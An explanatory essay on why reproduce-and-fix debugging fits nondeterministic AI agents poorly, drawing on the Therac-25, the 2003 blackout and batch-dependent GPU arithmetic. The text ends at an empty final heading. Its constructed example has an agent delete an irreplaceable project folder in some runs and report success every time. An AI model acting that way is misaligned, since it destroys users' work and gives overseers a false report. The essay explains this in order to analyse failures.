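# Nondeterministic AI agents and the limits of reproduce-and-fix failure analysis

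## How reproduce-and-fix works, and how a language-model agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let its output change files, accounts or other systems. When an agent does damage, the people responsible for it can use the method programmers use on other software, which is to reproduce the failure, find the defect that caused it, fix the defect, and check that the failure no longer happens. This method suits programs that do the same thing every time they run on the same input. Agents are often nondeterministic, meaning that their outcomes differ even when the inputs and settings are the same as far as the operator can control them.

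In a constructed example, the disk of a work machine is nearly full, and the operator tells an agent with command-line access to free some space. The disk holds a 40-gigabyte cache of downloaded packages, which the machine can fetch again at any time, and a 55-gigabyte project folder with no backup. The operator runs the task 100 times, each time on a fresh copy of the same disk, with the same model, prompt and settings. In every run, the agent checks how full the disk is, lists the largest folders, deletes one of them and reports that the job is done. It deletes the cache in 96 runs and the project folder in the other 4.

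### Fault, error, failure and root cause

The word "bug" is too imprecise for a case like this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

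A cleanup script can show a fault, an error and a failure in order. Suppose a programmer writes a command to delete the folder `$HOME/cache` and forgets the quotation marks around the path. The command works on most machines, but one user's home folder is `/home/ann lee`. The command line splits that path at the space, and the script, which runs with administrator's rights, deletes `/home/ann`, which belongs to someone else. The missing quotation marks are the fault, the split path is the error, and the lost folder is the failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until something activates it, and they call the input that activates it, here the space in the folder name, its activation pattern. Many errors never become failures. If the machine has no user called ann, for example, the path is still split but no other user's folder is deleted.

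Two details of these definitions matter for agents. A fault is an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, so it depends on the investigator's judgment, and two investigators may disagree. Avižienis and colleagues also measure failure against what the system is for, which a written specification can describe badly. An agent that deletes the project folder has followed its instruction literally, since it freed 55 gigabytes instead of 40, but by this standard it has still failed. One could say that the fault was in the instruction, which would make it a specification fault in their scheme.

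The term "root cause" comes from accident investigation, where people define it by a counterfactual. The Aerospace Corporation's guidance for United States space programs (2014) defines it as the ultimate cause or causes whose elimination would have prevented the failure. NASA distinguishes root causes from the direct cause. The direct cause is the part or piece of code that failed, and root causes are the events, conditions or organizational factors that produced it. In the cleanup script's failure, the direct cause is the missing quotation marks. The root cause might be that nobody at the company tests scripts on names with spaces.

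### The loop: reproduce, isolate, fix, verify

MIT's *Reading 9* (2023), a software construction course text, teaches the reproduce-and-fix loop with a small example. A function should return the most common word in a text, but when a user gives it all of Shakespeare's plays, more than 800,000 words, it returns "e". The programmer first confirms the result, then tries smaller inputs, such as half of the plays, a single play or one soliloquy, to see whether the answer is still wrong. With luck, she ends up with two tiny inputs that are almost identical, such as "c c, b", which fails, and "c c b", which works. The code that handles the comma is now the most likely cause. She fixes it, reruns both the small input and the full plays, and adds the small input to the tests that the team runs after every later change.

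A reproduction serves a different purpose at each stage of reproduce-and-fix. At the start, it is evidence that the report is true and that the programmer is looking at the failure the user saw. While she searches for the cause, it lets her change one thing, run the program and see whether the failure persists. After the repair, she uses it to check that the fix worked. O'Reilly's *Reproduce First, Ask Questions Later* states that without a reproduction, a programmer cannot watch the software misbehave, prove a theory about why it does, or demonstrate that a fix works.

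The search is the part with a theory behind it. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* starts from the usual definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have happened. (Zeller uses "defect" and "infection" for roughly what Avižienis and colleagues call fault and error.) This definition is too broad, because the program would not have failed without electricity either. Zeller therefore defines the actual cause as a difference between the world in which the failure occurs and the *closest possible* world in which it does not. For a program input, that is the smallest change that turns a failing input into a passing one, such as the comma above.

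In a large program, finding the smallest difference by eye is impractical. Zeller gives the example of the GNU C compiler, where a single state has 42,991 variables and a run passes through millions or billions of states. Delta debugging, the technique he describes, automates the search. An algorithm takes one failing run and one passing run, removes part of the difference between them, runs the program, and uses the result to decide which part to examine next. In the best case each test halves what is left, so about ten tests can isolate one difference among a thousand. The number of tests stays this low only if one run is enough to settle each test. If a test passes by luck, the algorithm discards the half that contains the cause and searches the other half.

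Zeller acknowledges this dependence. Historians cannot rerun the American presidential election of 2000 without Florida's butterfly ballots, but a programmer can repeat a run as often as she likes and change whatever she likes. He argues that this puts debugging in a better position than any other science to deal with actual causes. The runs must be repeatable, however: "Without determinism, there is no way to prove causality." Taken literally, that is too strong, since medical trials establish causes from outcomes that vary from patient to patient. But a trial needs many patients, and it measures a treatment's effect across a group. Zeller's method starts with one failing run and one passing run, and it explains the failing one.

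His definition also ties the search for a cause to the repair. A property can be called the cause only after someone has changed it and seen the failure disappear. He writes, "The proof of the error is in the fix" (using "error" in its everyday sense). MIT teaches students the same standard. They should see their own change take the program from failing to working, and understand why it did. A failure that stops on its own has probably not been fixed. Avižienis and colleagues add a final step, nonregression verification, to check that the correction has not broken something else. The method earns a lot of confidence on ordinary programs. *Debugging*, a set of lecture slides from Saarland University, includes a checklist item on whether the failure still occurs after the correction, with the note that if it does, "this should come as a big surprise".

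That surprise makes sense only under three assumptions. The first is that the fault lies in the artefact, meaning something that persists between runs and that an engineer can open and change, such as code or a configuration file. The second is that the same conditions trigger the fault each time, and the third is that removing it ends the failure.

All three had exceptions long before language models. Avižienis and colleagues count operators' mistakes and cosmic rays as faults, though neither is in the code. MIT warns that failures that depend on the timing of parallel threads may be hard to reproduce consistently. Removing one fault may not be enough, because several faults often cause a single failure, and Zeller notes that a change that fixes one failure may leave related failures in place. Programmers have treated these cases as awkward exceptions to a method that mostly works.

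### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The harness first assembles the prompt, a text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory and permissions, and the user's request. The model's context is everything it has as input at a given moment.

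Software then converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and appends it to the sequence. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the output ends.

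The output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the largest folders. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the request and its result to the end of the unchanged prompt, and queries the model again. When the text approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once (the context window), the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. That message ends the turn whether or not it is true, so all 100 runs in the disk example can finish with a report of success. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the changes it makes on the machine, with the closing message as an extra.

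Each output is added to the context, so it affects every later step. In a simplified version of the example, the 100 runs on the full disk are identical for the first two steps and diverge at the third, where the model writes a line of reasoning before its command. In 96 runs, it chooses the cache in that line. In the other 4, it chooses the project folder because the folder is the largest item on the disk and nobody has opened it for weeks. The context now identifies the project folder as the thing to delete, which makes the model likely to write the command that deletes it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, that line of reasoning is the error and the deletion is the failure. Real runs can diverge at many points, and the random draw is not the only cause.

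### Run, rerun, replay, resampling

A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. Write $h_t$ for the context before step $t$, $a_t$ for the model's output at that step, and $o_t$ for the result that comes back from the tool. The probability of a trajectory with $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

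where $p$ belongs to the model and $q$ to the environment, for a fixed starting state of the disk. (The final step has no tool result, so its $q$ is 1.) The operator in the example restores the disk before each run, which as far as she can tell fixes every $q$ at 1 and leaves only the model's outputs to vary.

There are three ways to revisit a failed run, and they differ in which of these factors they allow to vary. Suppose run 37 was one of the 4 failed runs.

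A *rerun* starts the task from the beginning, and the model makes every decision again. In the full-disk example, an engineer who reruns the task once will most likely see the agent clear the cache and may conclude that the user's report was wrong.

A *replay* re-executes run 37 using its stored model outputs and tool results instead of live calls. On a copy of the disk, the replay deletes the project folder every time without querying the model. The engineer can study the deletion for as long as she likes, but she can't learn from the replay how likely it was.

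*Resampling* holds run 37 fixed up to a chosen step and lets the agent continue live from there, usually many times. If she resamples from the start of step three, about 4 in 100 continuations will delete the project folder. If she also keeps the line of reasoning and resamples only the command, nearly all of the continuations may delete it.

Other sources use these terms differently, sometimes in reverse. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of 536 failures in systems of several cooperating agents, uses "Replay" for rebuilding the recorded steps before the failure and resuming live at the point where it happened, which is resampling in the sense above. It uses "resampling an entire execution" for a rerun. The study did not count an attempt as a reproduction if it failed in the same broad category but differed in its particulars. By that standard, a rerun in which the agent deleted the operator's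 photographs would not reproduce run 37, although it would still be a worrying failure.

### Where the fault is

Every copy of the cleanup script contains the faulty line, but the script fails only when a name contains a space. An engineer can find the space and use it to trace the failure to that line. The disk example has no such difference. The model, instructions, permissions and files are the same in all 100 runs, so anything an engineer could open and change is present in the 96 runs that succeed as well as the 4 that fail.

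Only the 4 failing runs share a stretch of generated text. By Zeller's test that text is a good candidate for the cause, since the closest run without the failure differs from run 37 in perhaps a handful of tokens. It doesn't work well as a fault, though, because it isn't in the artefact and was gone when the run ended. Deleting it from the record repairs nothing, because the next run will generate its own text.

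The other option is to say that all 100 runs contain the fault. It might be the permission to delete a folder with no backup, the vague instruction, or the model's tendency to choose the wrong folder 4 times in 100. On this reading, the fault lay dormant in the 96 runs that did no damage. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this, since in their account the computation itself, as well as an outside input, can activate a fault. But then the same fault under the same conditions usually does no harm, so a run without damage is no evidence that the fault has gone, and "removing" it may only reduce the number of damaging runs from 4 in 100 to 1 in 100.

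## Software faults that would not repeat, before language-model agents

Engineers faced failures they could not repeat on demand long before language-model agents. In the 1980s, Tandem Computers sold systems to customers who needed them to run without interruption. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of these systems. Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived review and testing, which would leave several thousand bugs. Yet after he excluded early problems with new products and failures of unduplicated disks, software accounted for only a quarter of the remaining 107 failures.

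### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Gray's explanation was that most surviving bugs do not cause a second failure when the operation is retried. He called a fault that fails on every retry a Bohrbug, because it is as solid as Bohr's model of the atom. Bohrbugs are easy to find in testing, so few reach customers. The remaining faults cause failures only in unusual circumstances, such as full storage, an overflowing counter or a race condition (where the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes reaches shared data first). Gray called these Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they tend to go away when a programmer looks at them.

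Gray tested the idea on the spooler, the program that queues jobs for the printer. Tandem had built it from processes with backups. When a process detected a fault, it stopped and its backup retried the operation. If the backup failed too, he counted the fault as a Bohrbug. This happened with 1 of the 132 faults in the spooler logs of several dozen systems.

This figure comes from a single program, in what Gray says was the only experiment he did. He also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which about 90% of the faults in system software had a recovery routine, and those routines kept the system running 76% of the time. By Gray's criterion, about three quarters of the covered faults were Heisenbugs, compared with more than 99% in the spooler.

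Gray's count also doesn't quite match the name "Heisenbug", which suggests a fault that disappears when someone looks for it. A retry can work because circumstances changed without anyone looking. *CMPSCI 691ST*, a set of university lecture notes (Uppal, 2011), describes a case where looking does matter. A program fails when compiled for speed but works when compiled for debugging, because debug mode often clears the memory before the program starts. Gray's 131 Heisenbugs may include no faults of this kind.

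A third term, Mandelbug, avoids the ambiguity. Named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, it means a fault whose triggering conditions are so complex that its failures look chaotic, whether or not anyone is observing the program. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, sorted flight-software anomalies from 18 missions of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory into Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs. They treat aging-related bugs as a subclass of Mandelbugs. One example is a bug that slowly uses up a program's memory, so that the program fails only after running for a long time. Engineers can isolate and remove a Bohrbug during testing. A Mandelbug is harder to find, but Grottke and colleagues point out that it may not need correcting, because a simple retry may work.

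### The Therac-25

Retrying is a poor answer when the first failure can kill someone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays that came out. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In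 the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

On July 26, 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a treatment, and its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice, and the machine shut down again. After the fifth shutdown, it locked. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

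AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected that one of the three small switches that sensed the turntable's position had briefly failed. Its engineers wired in the suspected error, found weaknesses in the design, and changed the system so that one bad switch could no longer give a false position. AECL then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", but it admitted in its report to the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible.

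The new switch logic did no harm itself, but AECL's claim that it was an improvement made a later injury harder to explain. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment on a machine with the new switches. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the claimed improvement. They looked for other causes, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury.

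The next accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, so she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and returned quickly to the bottom of the screen. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again. The patient had received a massive overdose and died five months later. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not produce a Malfunction 54. The hospital put it back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, the same message appeared, and that patient died within three weeks.

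This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked through the procedure with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the failure depended on how fast she edited the screen. Hager had to practice before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and AECL succeeded only after Hager explained that the editing must be fast.

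The reason was a coding error. After an operator entered the treatment mode, the software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but it checked only at the start. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to its new position while another kept the old beam settings. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the faulty check was the fault, the quick edit was its activation pattern, and the mismatch between turntable and beam was the error. An experienced operator was likely to type fast enough to trigger the error, which an engineer entering the data carefully would never see.

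The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then the problem stopped for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, could not reproduce the Tyler failure at first. After two months he found that new students edited the screen in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses. Protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the bug that killed patients in Texas only blew fuses and tripped breakers on the Therac-20.

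The last of the accidents, in Yakima on January 17, 1987, had another cause. Investigators again could not reproduce the overdose. The physicist reproduced part of it: a film exposed with the turntable in the wrong position seemed to match one that the operator had left under the patient. After a week of hardware checks, AECL read through the software and found a flaw that could explain how the beam had come on in that position. The program marked the turntable's position as unchecked by adding one to a variable, which it did several hundred times during setup. The variable could not exceed 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero, and at zero the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner conclude that the operator had pressed the "set" button at the moment the variable returned to zero.

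### The silent alarms of August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, left 50 million people in eight American states and Canada without power. Early that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and shut off. The operators did not know their information was out of date, and they discounted phone calls about worsening conditions.

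The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE Energy, which had made the system, looked for the fault. At first nobody knew whether the fault was in the software, and some people suspected a computer worm that had begun to spread three days earlier. A small team went through about a million lines of alarm-handling code and eventually found a race condition. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This happened only when the two writes came within milliseconds of each other. To make that happen in its Florida laboratory, the team added delays to the code and fed the program alarm inputs. The search took about eight weeks.

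Delays help by making the condition that triggers an existing fault common enough to study. Suppose that the first process leaves the data exposed for 1 millisecond, and that the second process writes at a random moment within the same second. The two collide about once in 1,000 attempts. If an engineer adds a delay that keeps the data exposed for half a second, they collide about half the time. Much stress testing of parallel programs relies on the same principle. To use a delay this way, though, the engineer needs some idea of where to put it.

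GE seems to have got that idea from reading the code. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* quotes FirstEnergy's spokesman as saying the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day", and reports that GE and a contractor found it through an intensive code audit. MIT's students learn to reproduce a failure before looking for its cause, but in this case much of the search came first, and the reproduction confirmed what the team had found.

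Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours (about 340 years) without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems keep ignoring research on how to build robust software. Unum is probably right about ordinary testing, but that does not explain why the alarms could fail without anyone in the control room noticing.

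Confirming the race condition did not settle what had caused the blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Council's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions and inaction of the people and organizations involved. GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities. FirstEnergy applied the fixes and, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, brought forward its plans to replace the whole system.

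### Retry, restart and redundancy

Gray's customers had no time to wait eight weeks for an explanation. His approach starts from the definition of availability, the probability that a system is working at a given moment:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

A conventional system of the period had a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about two weeks and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of 90 minutes, so it was available 99.6% of the time. If a backup process could take over in 5 seconds, availability would rise to about 99.9996% without anyone finding or fixing a bug.

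According to Gray, retrying in this way works only under three conditions. The program must be fail-fast, meaning it checks its own data and stops as soon as something is wrong. The second attempt must also differ a little from the first. Two processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep will survive a hardware fault in one of them, but not a Heisenbug, because both reach it in the same circumstances and fail in the same way. The system must also undo whatever the failed attempt left half done. Tandem did this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all get cancelled. The backup could cancel any unfinished transactions and start them again from the original request.

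The alarm software in Ohio kept looping with no sign of trouble, so it was not fail-fast. Unprocessed events piled up until its server failed. A backup server took over and failed 13 minutes later. A reboot shortly after three o'clock appeared to work, but nobody tested the alarm process, which was still down. In Hamilton, the operator's repeated presses of the proceed key were also retries. A transaction cannot undo a dose of radiation, or an agent's deletion of a folder that has no backup.

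Retry also weakens the case for repairing a fault. Gray cites a Tandem study that advised customers to install a software fix only if the bug was already causing them outages, and otherwise to wait for the next major release. Every change carries a risk, and most bugs are very unlikely to recur elsewhere. But the same study found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs with fixes that customers had not installed. Gray calls this a contradiction and reports that most sites preferred to leave their systems alone.

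### Removing the hazard without knowing the cause

A different response is to block the dangerous outcome regardless of its cause. After the Hamilton overdose, a consultant hired by the clinic's operator recommended a sensor, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for such a device in November 1985, but AECL did not comply at the time. The request did not depend on whether a switch or the software was to blame.

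After the second Tyler accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. This blocked the keystroke sequence known to trigger the fault but did not fix the flaw that injured the patient in Yakima nine months later. AECL did not announce the independent turntable sensor, a hardware interlock, or a circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong until after that accident.

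Leveson and Turner give two reasons to think that this kind of change protects against more than a bug fix does. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would also have prevented the Yakima overdose, although a different bug caused it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. The Chicago machine is further evidence, since it had the Tyler bug for years and never hurt anyone. The approach requires someone to describe the dangerous outcome in advance, which was fairly easy for a machine whose main hazard was a strong beam with the wrong equipment in front of it.

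### The hidden condition

The faults that investigators did explain had looked random because nobody was controlling, or even recording, the condition that mattered. In Tyler that condition was an edit completed within 8 seconds, and in Ohio it was two writes within a few milliseconds of each other. If operators in Yakima had pressed "set" at random moments during a long setup, about 1 press in 256 would have hit the flaw, and the machine would have seemed to have a 0.4% failure rate. But an engineer who could hold the counter at zero would have seen the check fail every time.

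The line between a Bohrbug and a Mandelbug therefore depends partly on what the investigator knows. Uppal defines a Bohrbug as a fault that fails consistently under conditions that are well defined "but possibly unknown". Once Hager knew that typing speed mattered, he and AECL could treat the Tyler fault like any other Bohrbug. He could also make the comparison that Zeller's method requires by typing the same prescription once slowly and once fast. Record-and-replay debuggers also rely on failures recurring under the same conditions, so they store the events of a run to let a programmer repeat it. Whether agent failures are Mandelbugs depends largely on whether there are conditions under which they fail consistently.

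People who know that a condition exists may still fail to find it. The first of the six overdoses happened at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. According to *Fatal Dose*, an article about the accidents, the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, stayed late that night and tried to produce a beam strong enough to have caused the injury. Each time he changed part of the prescribed treatment, the safety system shut off the beam. The clinic had no printed record of the treatment because someone had disabled the printing feature. Leveson and Turner found no way to determine which software errors, if any, caused the Marietta accident, the Hamilton accident or the first Yakima accident.

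## Why identical runs of an agent diverge

The operator in the full-disk example gave all 100 runs the same disk, model, prompt and settings, so the 4 failed runs must have differed from the other 96 in something she did not hold fixed. The obvious candidate is the random draw that picks each token. The server's arithmetic can also differ from run to run. On a real task, the provider may change the model or its settings, tools may return different results, and an earlier session may leave notes that a later one reads. The operator controls some of these conditions, the provider controls others, and a few depend on who else is using the same server.

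### The random draw

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it favors the high ones:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the decision at step three depends on a single token, "cache" or "project", with logits of 3.18 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the odds are $e^{3.18}$, or about 24 to 1, so the agent picks the cache 96% of the time and the project folder 4%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, so the agent picks the project folder about once in 577 runs. Doubling the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, and the project folder's share rises to 17%.

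As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The formula can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of exactly 0 the software just takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, every run would then delete the cache, but only because the correct folder already had the highest logit. If the project folder had a 60% chance at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0 would raise the failure rate from 60% to 100%.

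Developers use sampling deliberately because it lets them generate several different solutions and keep the one that works. They can also make sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a computer usually generates random numbers. The same seed produces the same random numbers, but sampling also depends on the model's probabilities, so the output repeats only if those are the same too.

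Whoever sends a request can set the temperature if the service allows it. According to the *Migration guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to models from many companies, instead ignores the setting for Opus 4.7.

Software between the operator and the model can also make runs diverge. *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), a changelog entry for Agno, describes a bug in that framework for building agents. Agno had treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so requests to Claude ran near the default of 1.0 without any warning. An operator who set the temperature to 0 and still saw her runs vary might have spent days looking for a subtler cause.

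### Rounding and near-ties

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the result still depends on which logit is highest. Computers calculate logits using floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Horace He illustrates the problem with three-digit decimals in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, has to be rounded.

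This limit makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds up to 1,240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

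*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that were identical up to a certain token. At that point in the first answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the answers diverged there. Low precision can also round two close logits to the same number, and then the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen.

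### Why the order of addition changes

A common explanation is timing. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations in parallel, and if each adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions varies from run to run. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads. If this is right, the variation would be a race condition, like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software.

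Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of GPU threads is almost never why identical runs diverge. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result down to the last bit. Computing a model's next token normally involves no step in which the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same outputs.

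A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, to make better use of the hardware. The other requests in a customer's batch change from run to run, and she can neither see nor choose them. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. With many requests, each of the GPU's cores has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them and combines the partial results. This groups the numbers differently, so the total may round differently. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load, and so varying batch size, is the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic at temperature 0.

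The server's cache has a similar effect. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 groups its sums differently from one that reads all 150 at once. An agent sends its growing context back to the model at every step, and the server may have more of it cached in one run than in another.

To test the batch explanation, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers. The lab then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the kind of proof Zeller asks for, because the lab changed the suspected cause and the variation disappeared.

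The experiment used one model and one prompt, but others have found the same pattern. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Each test consisted of 50 trials with prompts sent in varying batches. The standard kernels produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the fixed-order kernels produced only one output in every test.

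To measure how often server load changes a model's answers, Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a smaller Qwen model at temperature 0, under three levels of load. The response text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the average alone would not have revealed the changed answers.

### What deterministic serving costs

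A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. Such a kernel can't rearrange its work to suit the load, which makes it slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. In September 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%.

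Deterministic modes can slow larger models on several GPUs much more. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another open-source serving program, on machines with four GPUs. Each output token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with standard settings, though some of the largest slowdowns came from servers whose queues kept growing. With their own system, Detent, each token took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent lets the server keep many of its fast kernels and holds constant only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel the server picks.

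*LLM-42* (2026) reports that when requests share a server, a single request for deterministic output forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. Its alternative is to generate tokens at full speed, check them afterwards using a fixed order of addition, and discard any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most kernels unchanged and pads the batches so that the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape.

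Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use some of this. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a deterministic mode that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature, tested on open models such as DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both accept a seed, so they can repeat a random draw at temperatures above 0. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's version changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

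Customers of a hosted model can change only the settings the provider exposes, and Anthropic's newer Opus models don't accept a temperature of 0. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic inference as mostly limited to debugging and verification.

Deterministic serving makes future runs repeatable, but it can't recover a past run made without it. If run 37 deleted the project folder on a standard server, nobody recorded which requests shared its batches. An engineer who switches to the deterministic mode afterwards gets a run that repeats exactly, but that run may well clear the cache instead of deleting the folder. Xin and colleagues state that Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, model and set of fixed choices, so moving to different GPUs can change them.

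### Changes on the provider's side

The same request can be handled differently in June and July if an intermediary changes how it forwards requests. Before June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored a setting for reasoning effort when it forwarded requests to Claude 4.6 and later models. Since then it has passed the setting on. An agent whose requests had always included the setting could start to behave differently that day, although its operator had changed nothing. OpenRouter published a notice, but an operator who missed it would have had no warning.

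Defaults also change when an operator switches to a newer model. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that doesn't specify "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. The amount of text at each effort level has also changed since Opus 4.7. Anthropic also offers an optional fallback that sends a request to another model if the first one refuses it, so different models may handle different steps of the same run.

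The user of a finished agent product controls even less. An update to the harness can change its standing instructions between two runs of the same prompt. A provider can also move a model to new hardware or install new kernels, which can alter the rounding even if the weights stay the same.

A provider's change can shift the failure rate for every run after a certain date, whereas random draws scatter failures among the runs. If the operator in the full-disk example had spread her 100 runs over two months, the 4 failures might all have come from the second month, after such a change. Her 4% failure rate would then combine results from two different agents.

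### Tool results, timing and leftover state

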